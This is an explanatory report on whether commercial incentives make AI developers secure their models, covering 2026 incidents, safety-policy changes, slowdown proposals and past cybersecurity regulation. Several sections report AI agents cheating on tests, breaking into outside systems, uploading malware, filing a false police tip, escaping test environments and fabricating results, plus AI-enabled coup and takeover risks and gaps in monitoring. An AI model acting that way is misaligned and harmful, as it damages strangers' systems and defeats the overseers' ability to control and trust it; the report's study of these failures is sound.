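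Belfield argues that a joint project could be more secure than projects run by technology companies, because training would take place at heavily guarded facilities. It could also be more legitimate and less threatening to other countries than a purely American one. The proposal assumes that better models will keep requiring far more computing power, so that only the richest companies and states can afford to train them. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if developers found a cheaper method, because a group outside the partnership could then build a frontier model without the partnership's chips. The full plan also includes domestic regulation, an international inspection agency and a treaty on chips, and might take decades.

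A single project would give thieves fewer targets. If the five developers in the earlier example each accepted a 1.4% risk of theft, merging them into one equally secure project would cut the chance of a theft from about 7% to 1.4%. But hostile intelligence agencies would then concentrate on that project, so it would need stronger defences than any of the five to keep the risk that low.

### People who expect it

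Other writers predict state control without necessarily wanting it. They usually expect "soft nationalization", in which the government gains control in small steps and never formally takes over a company. It might first require reports on large training runs, later insist on approving them, and eventually appoint members of the company's board.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation in this sense has already begun. The US government has taken a stake in the chip maker Intel, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Kalash thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize an AI company, but recommends limited public stakes. These could be non-voting shares, which would give citizens some of the profits but give the government no say over security.

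In a June 2024 interview quoted in *Control Plane*, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a joint venture between the government, AI companies and cloud providers. He also said that intelligence agencies, at the very least, needed to run the companies' security. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Sam Altman said in early 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this did not seem very likely.

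### Talent, capital, competition and power

Ball's first objections to nationalisation concern staffing and cost. Foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier companies, and a secret government project might be unable to employ them. Taxpayers who already dislike privately funded data centres would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps trillions, on public ones. An allied partnership would reduce both problems by sharing the cost and admitting researchers from member countries, but it would still exclude Chinese researchers.

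A single project would also end competition between developers. That would remove one reason to neglect security, but customers could no longer switch to a better model and researchers could no longer take a rejected idea to a rival. If the project's leaders chose a bad security design, no other developer could show that a different one worked better. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that people have called for central control during every major technological revolution. That history is a reason to be sceptical of such calls, but earlier information technologies could not break into other people's computers on their own.

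The most serious objection to state control is that it could give a few people enormous power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how this could lead to a coup. Leaders normally need soldiers and officials to carry out a coup, and those people can refuse, but leaders could replace them with loyal AI systems. A small group with exclusive access to the best models could also use them for hacking, persuasion and planning. Forethought recommends auditing models for secret loyalties and giving several parties access to frontier systems.

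Company executives could also misuse exclusive access, so this risk weighs most heavily against merging all development into one project, whether a government or a company runs it. Partial controls can also concentrate power. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases could strengthen a few companies and agencies while drawing money and attention away from repairing vulnerable computer systems.

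### Leicht's case for dividing the power

Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down* (August 2026), predicts that the US government will take control of frontier AI, and asks how to limit the damage. He calls this view "optimistic fatalism". He argues that states have always tried to control technologies that threaten their monopoly on violence. An intelligence official will ask whether somebody could get past a model's safeguards or steal the model from a data centre, and an honest company can only answer that this is unlikely or would take time. He expects that officials and frightened politicians will not accept that answer once the danger is visible.

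Governments failed to stop the spread of strong encryption, but Leicht thinks AI is easier to control because it depends on large data centres and vulnerable investments. The government could also use the best models to monitor chips and keep other developers behind, so its control could last. At first it would need no new laws, because developers would agree to informal requests, either because they feared something worse or because they were concerned about their own models.

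Events since then have been mixed. Officials lifted the June restrictions on Anthropic's models within weeks, and the White House chose a voluntary accord with the companies in September. Leicht expected such reversals and argues that some control usually remains after each one, which makes his prediction hard to disprove in the short term. The prediction could also be self-fulfilling if companies stop resisting a change they consider inevitable, a possibility Leicht raised in the title of an earlier essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*.

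His recommendation holds even if part of the prediction is wrong. He wants to divide control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside organisations. Licensed auditors could be one of those organisations, and could check a government project as well as a private company, as long as the officials running the project could not revoke their licences.

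Leicht argues that offering the government shares with special powers would backfire, according to ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*. Public ownership creates a conflict of interest, because a government that owns part of a developer loses money if it delays the developer's model. Its position would be much like that of an auditor whose income depends on the client.

If Leicht is right that AI could make state control permanent, Congress would have to divide the power early. An administration that already controlled the best models, the chips and the information about both would have little reason to share them later.

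## What AI companies have done when security was costly

If the economic argument is right, developers will protect their models when protection is cheap or clearly profitable, and hold back when it would slow them down. The leading companies have made public promises about security since 2023, and several had serious incidents in 2026, so there is now some evidence of their conduct to compare with this prediction.

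### Promises to prevent theft

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the original policy was a set of conditional commitments. If a model became good enough at biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company also committed to pausing development if it lacked the required safeguards.

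Anthropic called its stricter protection against theft the ASL-3 Security Standard. On 14 May 2025, shortly before the standard first applied to a model, Anthropic narrowed the list of people the standard had to stop. The earlier version left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, while the new version left out all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision to a footnote.

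AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety practices, considers the change much more important. The exception covers employees who can request access to systems that process the model weights, and there are probably many. Many outside hackers can take over an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its own employees cannot stop those hackers either. The blog presumes Anthropic changed the standard because it could not meet the old one. The timing supports this explanation but does not prove it. RAND counts disgruntled employees among the attackers that SL3 should stop, so a developer could meet Anthropic's revised standard without reaching SL3.

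In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy. The company now publishes roadmaps with security and safety goals, and Risk Reports that estimate the danger from its models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause development when the policy did not require it, but this is much weaker than a commitment to pause. Other changes made the policy stricter. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

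The table compares the published policies of three companies before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, based on AI Lab Watch's analysis.

| Company | Promised protection against theft | When the company might relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stops most attackers, but not states that specifically target the company, or many insiders | A rival reaches the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards |
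| OpenAI | General security measures, without saying which attackers they should stop | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Recommended levels from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on the model | Other companies do not adopt similar protections |

Under the conditions OpenAI set for its exception, it would have to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has since added a separate chapter on security.

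These exceptions resemble the airlines' luggage problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. AI Lab Watch adds that a developer cannot easily prove how secure it is. Competitors will therefore worry that others are cutting corners, and each can cite its own written exception to justify doing the same.

Companies have sometimes reported their own lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed some tests three days late and had left out basic techniques for measuring what a model could do. It judged the added risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. An outside regulator might have made the same decisions, but Anthropic itself reported the breach, assessed it and changed the rule.

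### Estimates of how secure the companies are

Outside estimates are guesses from limited information. In a February 2024 talk, Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. In the published version, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he argues that commercial incentives might be enough to get companies to SL3, and a few to SL4, but not to SL5. He guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget.

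AI Lab Watch later inferred the companies' plans from their safety policies. It concluded that they intended to reach only SL3 or SL4 for very powerful models, and judged that OpenAI's measures for models with "High" capabilities amounted to SL2 or slightly better. Ladish relied on his experience and AI Lab Watch relied on public documents, so neither estimate shows how a company's defences would perform against a real attack. Both estimates also predate the incidents of 2026.

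There is still no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said after the November 2026 elections that the Chinese government could well be stealing weights from American companies, but gave no evidence. In 2024, Ladish already expected that such thefts had happened. He pointed out that most state hacking goes undetected, citing leaked NSA target lists that contain many victims whose cases never became public. The lack of a confirmed theft is therefore only weak evidence that the weights are safe.

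A confirmed theft would not prove that the developer had weak incentives, either. The US government badly wanted to protect the designs of its F-35 fighter, but China still stole many of them by attacking less secure contractors first. The developer would have a much harder time arguing that it had done all it reasonably could if the thief resembled the hacking group Lapsus$, which Ladish describes as not far from a group of teenagers. Lapsus$ got into the chip maker Nvidia by deceiving people and took source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords.

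Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation. Developers have a strong commercial reason to prevent it, and Anthropic's chief executive has asked the US government to crack down on it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case of a developer failing to control its own models. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that around 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together to cheat during internal tests of hacking ability. OpenAI had accidentally given them some impossible tasks. The agents attacked both Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems without being told to.

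| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | The agents begin communicating with each other in ways OpenAI did not expect |
| Early July | The agents cause an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unknown attacker's AI agents broke in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 29 July | OpenAI discloses that the agents also used accounts at four other services |
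| 26 August | OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publish reports |
| September | OpenAI discloses that it is notifying further organisations about its agents' activity online |

Hugging Face bore much of the immediate burden. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models the company hosts for the public. Staff had to rebuild the affected servers, replace credentials and reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried to analyse the records with commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff switched to an open-weight model they could run themselves.

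The agents also affected other organisations. On 29 July OpenAI reported that it had found no large-scale impact on the four other services (Demir, 2026, *OpenAI, güvenlik ihlaliyle sonuçlanan testte sanılandan fazla hizmetin etkilendiğini duyurdu*). OpenAI later told organisations including governments and universities that its models might have bypassed their security or made their websites less available, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, yapay zekanın güvenlik sınırlarını aşmasının ardından bilgilendiriyor*.

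Hugging Face detected the break-in within days, while OpenAI's agents had misbehaved for two months without anyone realising what they were doing, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The agents also exposed some of OpenAI's internal data to the public internet, so OpenAI had selfish reasons to catch them. Indifference to other people's losses therefore cannot fully explain the long delay.

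One finding in OpenAI's technical report fits the economic argument better. OpenAI concluded that the system-level guardrails on its commercial products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The company therefore knew how to catch such behaviour but had not applied the same protection to its internal tests. It had disabled some safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full abilities, which is a good reason to let a model attempt an attack inside a test but not to leave it unmonitored.

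OpenAI has since promised tighter controls on access to its research network, regular automated security tests, wider monitoring of its models, and a central team for handling incidents. It also slowed some research. These changes are substantial, but they came only after OpenAI's agents had harmed another company and the attack had become international news.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic had similar failures on a smaller scale. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic blamed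 the models as well as the configuration mistake, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

On 9 October Anthropic reported more cases, from internal use as well as tests, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic described the impact as minimal. In one case, in July, a small Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it apparently did not mislead an investigation, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

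After the October cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Many commercial agents work online, so the company accepted that some tests would be less realistic in order to prevent further harm to strangers. But the suspension came more than two months after Anthropic had disclosed the first break-ins. A company that gave full weight to outsiders' losses might have stopped the tests in July and restored access once it understood the problem.

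These incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were part of a wider pattern. In May 2026 METR published a report on 44 cases in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments or fabricating results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and extensive private information for the study. xAI did not take part. The number of known cases partly depends on how willing companies are to look for them and share what they find, so a developer with no published incidents may know less about its own agents.

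### What outsiders were allowed to examine

OpenAI invited three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack. It limited them to one week of the agents' activity and let them read the records only in its offices, where they spent six days in total. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, argued that the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which was mostly outside the investigation's scope, was probably more important. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that the team learned about the agents' complex way of organising themselves only on its last day.

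The investigators had so little time that they had to use AI to search the records, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one. OpenAI nevertheless supported publication of METR's 91-page report, which was more detailed than OpenAI's own report on the week in question. OpenAI had also invited the investigators in, which suggests that it was not concerned only with its reputation.

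Outside testers already had little time to study new models before release. In July 2026, some told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often shared a single connection to a model with other testers, which limited how many questions they could ask. Testing had also become more expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp wanted to build a harder hacking test using unpublished software weaknesses, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also buy.

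Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, traced several of these problems to access being voluntary. Companies can withdraw it, so testers have to "stay on their good side". Racing explains why a developer would shorten the tests, since every extra week delays its income. It is a less convincing reason to limit how many questions testers can ask, because answering more would use some computing power but need not delay a release.

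Pre-release testing would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which happened inside the company. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a badly behaved model can do harm during training or internal tests.

Anthropic gave METR much deeper access in the autumn. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In a separate review in November, METR concluded that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated this acceleration.

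That criticism matters more since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, because the company now relies on Risk Reports to tell the public how dangerous its models are. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The company had given METR access and accepted an unflattering published review. But it had also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the redaction protected the public and how much protected Anthropic's lead.

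### When companies accepted a cost

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

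OpenAI had promised something like this in advance. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model with Critical abilities needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI kept this voluntary promise even though doing so interrupted work on an important product, which is evidence that such promises have some value. However, it did so less than three weeks after admitting responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, when customers and politicians were watching closely, so it is harder to know what the company would have done under less scrutiny.

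Moonshot, a Chinese developer, gave up some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data before releasing it in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The loss was modest, since the model still scored far above its predecessor's 33%. But removing the material mattered more than it would have for a closed model, because Moonshot then published the weights.

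Other sacrifices are difficult to measure. Zee News' *It can take over the internet* reports that Sam Altman told Fortune OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment". He also said the company felt no pressure to go public, so it is unclear how much it gave up. Dario Amodei claims that Anthropic has repeatedly sacrificed revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and Project Glasswing did delay a general release. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its short-term interests and sometimes doesn't.

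Jon Benton, who left Anthropic in late summer, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety". Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in September, warning that developers were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* treats Coxon's resignation as the latest trigger for what the companies' leaders did next.

### The call to slow down together

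Amodei called for slower development on 12 September 2026 (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Within nine hours, the leaders of the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

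1. Each company gives independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither offered to slow down alone.

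The simplest explanation is that the executives meant what they said. If they had wanted only good publicity, they could have stopped at the September essay or the White House Accord. But by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of AI development.

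Critics see self-interest in Anthropic's proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that commercial ambition comes first. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares, and it did not delay the sale. Karpf argues that all of its proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already uses many of the tests and audits it wants the government to require of others. A general slowdown could also help the leading companies stay ahead. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* connects this suspicion to economist George Stigler's argument that regulatory capture is the rule rather than the exception.

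Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. If an evaluator works beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of their pay, the obvious next step is to apply for a job there. Bank supervisors have a similar arrangement, but the government requires banks to accept them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited by a company have neither protection.

President Trump shared this suspicion of motives but drew the opposite conclusion. He called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Xi Jinping was also suspicious and called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

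A collective-action problem explains the details of the call better than good intentions or self-interest alone. The companies promised to act alone where doing so would barely affect their position in the race, and asked for coordination on the measure that would make a company lose customers if it acted alone. The earlier racing example suggests that executives who sincerely wanted more caution would act this way. This also fits AI Lab Watch's view that no company plans to reach SL5 alone, since doing so would slow it down.

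Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have modeled such a race mathematically, according to The New Indian Express. Their model has two competitors and includes the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is anything to win. In one outcome, called Trust, both competitors would prefer to pause, but each fears being exploited by the other. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the other competitor rushes to catch up.

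The American companies' situation looks like Trust, in which credible checks could make a pause possible. Amodei treats China as the competitor in Subversion, and therefore wants tighter controls on chip exports as well as a slowdown. But in the model, Subversion ends when the trailing competitor becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Checks would be difficult in either case, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from the outside like one answering users' questions, whereas satellites could count the missiles limited by Cold War treaties.

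The race does not excuse everything the companies did. OpenAI could have monitored its internal tests with methods it already used for customers, and Anthropic could have suspended internet access when it discovered the first break-ins. Neither measure required a competitor's agreement. Such failures may reflect haste or poor management more than a deliberate choice to save money. A general slowdown would reduce haste but might do little to improve management.

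### Evidence that would settle the question

Measuring how far companies' incentives fall short would require information that they mostly keep private. The most useful information would be a record of the security measures that their own experts recommended and managers rejected, with each measure's expected cost, the delay it would have caused and the reason for rejecting it. If managers usually rejected measures because a rival would gain ground, the main problem would be the race between companies. If they usually did so because the benefits would go to outsiders, the main problem would be externalities, which a slowdown would not fix.

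AI Lab Watch suggests that each company publish the level of security it would consider appropriate if it had no competitors, and admit when it falls short. A company might exaggerate its good intentions, so this would work best if the same outside team also staged realistic attacks on every developer's systems. The team could keep the weaknesses secret and publish only which kinds of attackers each company could probably stop.

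Incident records would help estimate the harm to outsiders if they included when each incident began, when the company noticed it, when it told the victims and what the victims lost. METR has called on companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, with enough access to run the models and examine their training data. Wiblin wants Congress to question company staff under oath about the attack on OpenAI's own systems and about any safety tests too embarrassing to publish.

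Even complete records would contain little evidence of theft by a foreign state, because the developer may never notice it. The public may therefore get good evidence about how companies control their AI agents long before it learns whether they have protected their model weights.

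## What public intervention achieved in cybersecurity

Electricity companies, chemical plants, banks and cloud providers have also had to decide how much to spend on security that partly protects other people. In each industry, the government or the industry itself eventually wrote common rules. The record of these rules is the closest available test of what public intervention could do for frontier AI, but it is imperfect because regulators have usually measured whether companies followed the rules and rarely whether attackers did less damage.

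### How RAND compared security regimes

The broadest comparison is RAND's 2025 study of seven US regimes. Mitch and colleagues examined why each regime began, who ran it, and how it checked companies' compliance and punished violations. They chose regimes that differed in who led them, what they protected, and whether companies had to take part. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry, and cybersecurity, though few worked for an AI developer at the time.

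Governments have intervened in companies' cybersecurity for three reasons. In electricity and card payments, one careless company can endanger all the others. In chemicals and nuclear power, a failure could be catastrophic for people who live nearby and have no say in how much the company spends on security. In other sectors, companies hold sensitive data that belongs to patients or to the government. When the government sets conditions for handling its own data, it acts as a careful customer rather than correcting a market failure.

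Little public data exists on how secure the regulated companies became, so Mitch and colleagues could not draw firm conclusions about which approach works best. They could compare how widely companies complied, but they had no comparable group of unregulated companies.

The evidence is strongest on the need for outside checks. The US Defense Department used to let contractors vouch for their own compliance with its cybersecurity requirements. In 2019, auditors examined a sample and found that contractors had not consistently put the required protections in place. Some did not use multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password at login. The department now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment to win contracts. Audits of compliance with health-data rules found similar problems. These audits don't prove that better-protected contractors lost less data, but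 they give good reason to doubt any AI security promise that only the developer has checked.

### Electricity

The electricity industry relied on voluntary standards for nearly four decades. In 1965 a blackout that began in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States without power. Electricity companies share power when demand is high, so neglect at one company can black out its neighbours. The US government then recommended voluntary reliability measures, and the industry set up a council, now called NERC, to write them.

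NERC, the electricity industry's own standards body, had no power to make companies follow its standards, and some never fully did. It asked Congress for legal backing because its members could not rely on each other to comply. In 2003 North America had its largest blackout, and in 2005 Congress made the standards mandatory and allowed penalties for breaking them.

The 2003 blackout was an accident, caused by overgrown trees and failing software, so it is better evidence about reliability than about hacking. But the same law now supports cybersecurity standards, which NERC drafts and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and enforces. This arrangement uses the industry's knowledge but makes the standards less strict. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal programmes. It found that NERC's standards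 did not fully cover the practices that a leading standards organisation recommended.

In March 2026 FERC approved 11 updated standards, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. FERC also required intruder detection and better protection of remote users' passwords on computer systems it classes as low-impact. An attack on one such system would do limited damage, but a coordinated attack on many could disrupt the grid.

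### Chemical plants

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal government created the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them from the plants that hold them. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of such a site. Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 goals, such as deterring theft and protecting computers, but could choose its own methods. A university, for example, could control access to one laboratory instead of fencing an open campus.

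According to figures from CISA in HS Today's *CFATS Expiration*, the agency, which ran the programme, screened more than 40,000 facilities and classed 3,200 as high-risk. Its inspectors made about 160 visits a month, and more than a third revealed security gaps, which the sites then had to fix. CISA also estimated that the programme had improved security at high-risk sites by nearly 60% on average. However, CISA wanted Congress to restore the programme, and its estimate describes the sites' defences rather than any fall in attacks. The inspection results are more convincing, because each gap was a specific weakness that the company had missed or left alone.

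The programme's cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants became outdated. In 2020 GAO found that the government had not reviewed or updated it in more than a decade, and some companies no longer found the standards relevant. Flexible goals alone did not keep the programme current, because companies and inspectors still needed up-to-date advice on how to meet them.

The programme then ended in July 2023, when Congress let its legal authority expire. Congress had still not renewed it by November 2026, largely because one senator had objected, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*. Companies can no longer use the programme to check workers against the government's terrorist watchlist, and CISA can inspect a site only if the owner invites it. If inspectors had continued at their earlier pace, they would have found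 gaps on more than 2,000 further visits by now.

### Payment cards

The payment-card industry wrote its own security standard after thieves repeatedly stole card data. Banks and card companies pay for much of the resulting fraud, so they had a strong reason to act, and they could pressure any shop that wanted to accept cards. This is the best case for self-regulation among the regimes RAND studied.

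The standard's 12 requirements can be detailed because shops, banks and payment processors all handle similar data. A company that cannot meet a requirement as written may use another method if it can show that the method provides the same protection.

Checking was a weaker part of the system. Approved scanning companies search shops' systems for known flaws, and automation lets them check a very large number of businesses cheaply. But Mitch and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which some scanners did not consistently detect known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates. Shops also choose and pay for the scans, which creates the same conflict of interest as in other private audits.

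### Cloud services

The US government created FedRAMP in 2011 to check the security of cloud services before federal agencies used them. Previously, each agency had made its own assessment. Under FedRAMP, a provider whose service passed one thorough review could sell it to the whole government. The requirements depend on how much harm a breach could do, so they are stricter for a service that holds police records than for one that holds public documents.

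The reviews were slow. In the ten years to mid-2024, FedRAMP authorised fewer than 350 services, and more than 75 others were still waiting (FedRAMP, 2025). Some agencies stopped waiting and used services without authorisation, so the strict process left part of the government with no common check.

In March 2026 ProPublica described how delay could also weaken a review that did take place. In 2020 FedRAMP asked Microsoft to show how GCC High, its cloud service for sensitive government data, encrypted information as it moved between servers. Reviewers spent almost five years asking for detailed diagrams but never got the detail they wanted. Microsoft replied that there was no standard for such diagrams and that it had supplied the information in other ways.

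Agencies could use Microsoft's GCC High while FedRAMP reviewed it, and it spread through the government and the defence industry. In late 2024 FedRAMP approved it even though the reviewers lacked confidence in its security, largely because so many agencies already relied on it. Microsoft had hired and paid the outside assessors. According to a former reviewer, two assessment firms told FedRAMP privately that they could not get the information they needed. The official reports did not include this warning, and one of the firms stands by its recommendation of the product.

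FedRAMP has since become much faster. GSA (2025), the federal agency that houses the programme, reported that the average wait had fallen from more than a year to about five weeks, helped by automation and less paperwork. By FedRAMP's count, it completed 144 authorisations in the 2025 fiscal year and cleared its backlog. But ProPublica found that the programme had only about two dozen employees left and its smallest budget in a decade, and former staff called it little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that it had strengthened oversight. The number of approvals cannot settle the dispute, because efficient reviewers and careless ones would both approve services quickly.

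Customers can use a service unsafely even if its approval was sound. GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) examined four federal agencies and found that they varied in how well they applied three important cloud security practices and made sure their contractors complied.

### How US policy moved towards requirements

For companies outside these special regimes, the US government relied mainly on the market. The Bush administration's 2003 *National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace* stated that regulation would not be the primary means of protecting computer networks and that the market was expected to provide the main pressure for improvement.

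In 2012 senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins introduced a bill that would have let the Department of Homeland Security set security requirements for the most critical infrastructure. The US Chamber of Commerce and many Republicans opposed it as a burden on business. The sponsors then made the standards voluntary and offered benefits to companies that adopted them, but in August and again in November the bill fell short of the 60 Senate votes it needed.

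In February 2013 President Obama used his existing powers to order NIST to write a cybersecurity framework with industry. NIST published it a year later and released version 2.0 in 2024. The framework gives companies a common way to organise their security work, from identifying what they need to protect to recovering from an attack. It remains voluntary for most companies. It also sets no minimum standard, so a company can truthfully say it uses the framework and still have weak defences.

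#### Sharing information

In 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical details of threats with the government or each other. The act does not require them to share anything.

The law had a ten-year limit, and Congress has struggled to renew it. It lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, has held up a long-term renewal because he wants changes to protect free speech. Congress has extended the law only until 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it to 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's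 *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

The lapses offer some evidence of what the law achieves. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reported that the 2025 lapse seemed to have limited effect on sharing. The law may matter less than its supporters believe, but companies had good reason to expect a renewal within weeks and might behave differently if the protection ended permanently. Industry groups told Congress that another lapse would threaten the Gold Eagle clearinghouse.

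#### Pipelines

Pipelines offer the clearest comparison between voluntary and compulsory security, because the same agency tried both. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began voluntary reviews in 2003. Its staff visited companies, asked about their security planning and followed up on what they found. TSA expects to make about 21 such visits a year, so it would need almost five years to visit each of the 100 largest operators once.

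In May 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and drivers queued for petrol. Within about two months, TSA had issued compulsory cybersecurity requirements under emergency powers it already held. TSA (2022) revised them a year later to concentrate on four outcomes:

1. The systems that run the pipeline can keep working safely if hackers get into the office network, and the other way round.
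2. Only authorised people can reach critical systems.
3. The company continuously watches for attacks and corrects problems.
4. The company reduces the risk from software that it has not yet updated.

Operators had to explain in a plan how they would achieve these outcomes. At first, many misunderstood how much detail TSA wanted and often had to revise and resubmit their plans. TSA worked through the problems with each operator individually. TSA (2026) reported that every covered operator had an approved plan by January 2026. The programme focuses on the 100 largest operators, which carry 85% of the hazardous liquids and natural gas moved through US pipelines.

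This is a real change from occasional voluntary visits, and the paperwork is modest. Operators estimate that keeping the plans and records up to date takes about 800 hours a year, less than half of one full-time job. That excludes the cost of the defences. The approvals show only that TSA found the plans adequate, and nobody knows how many attacks the plans have stopped.

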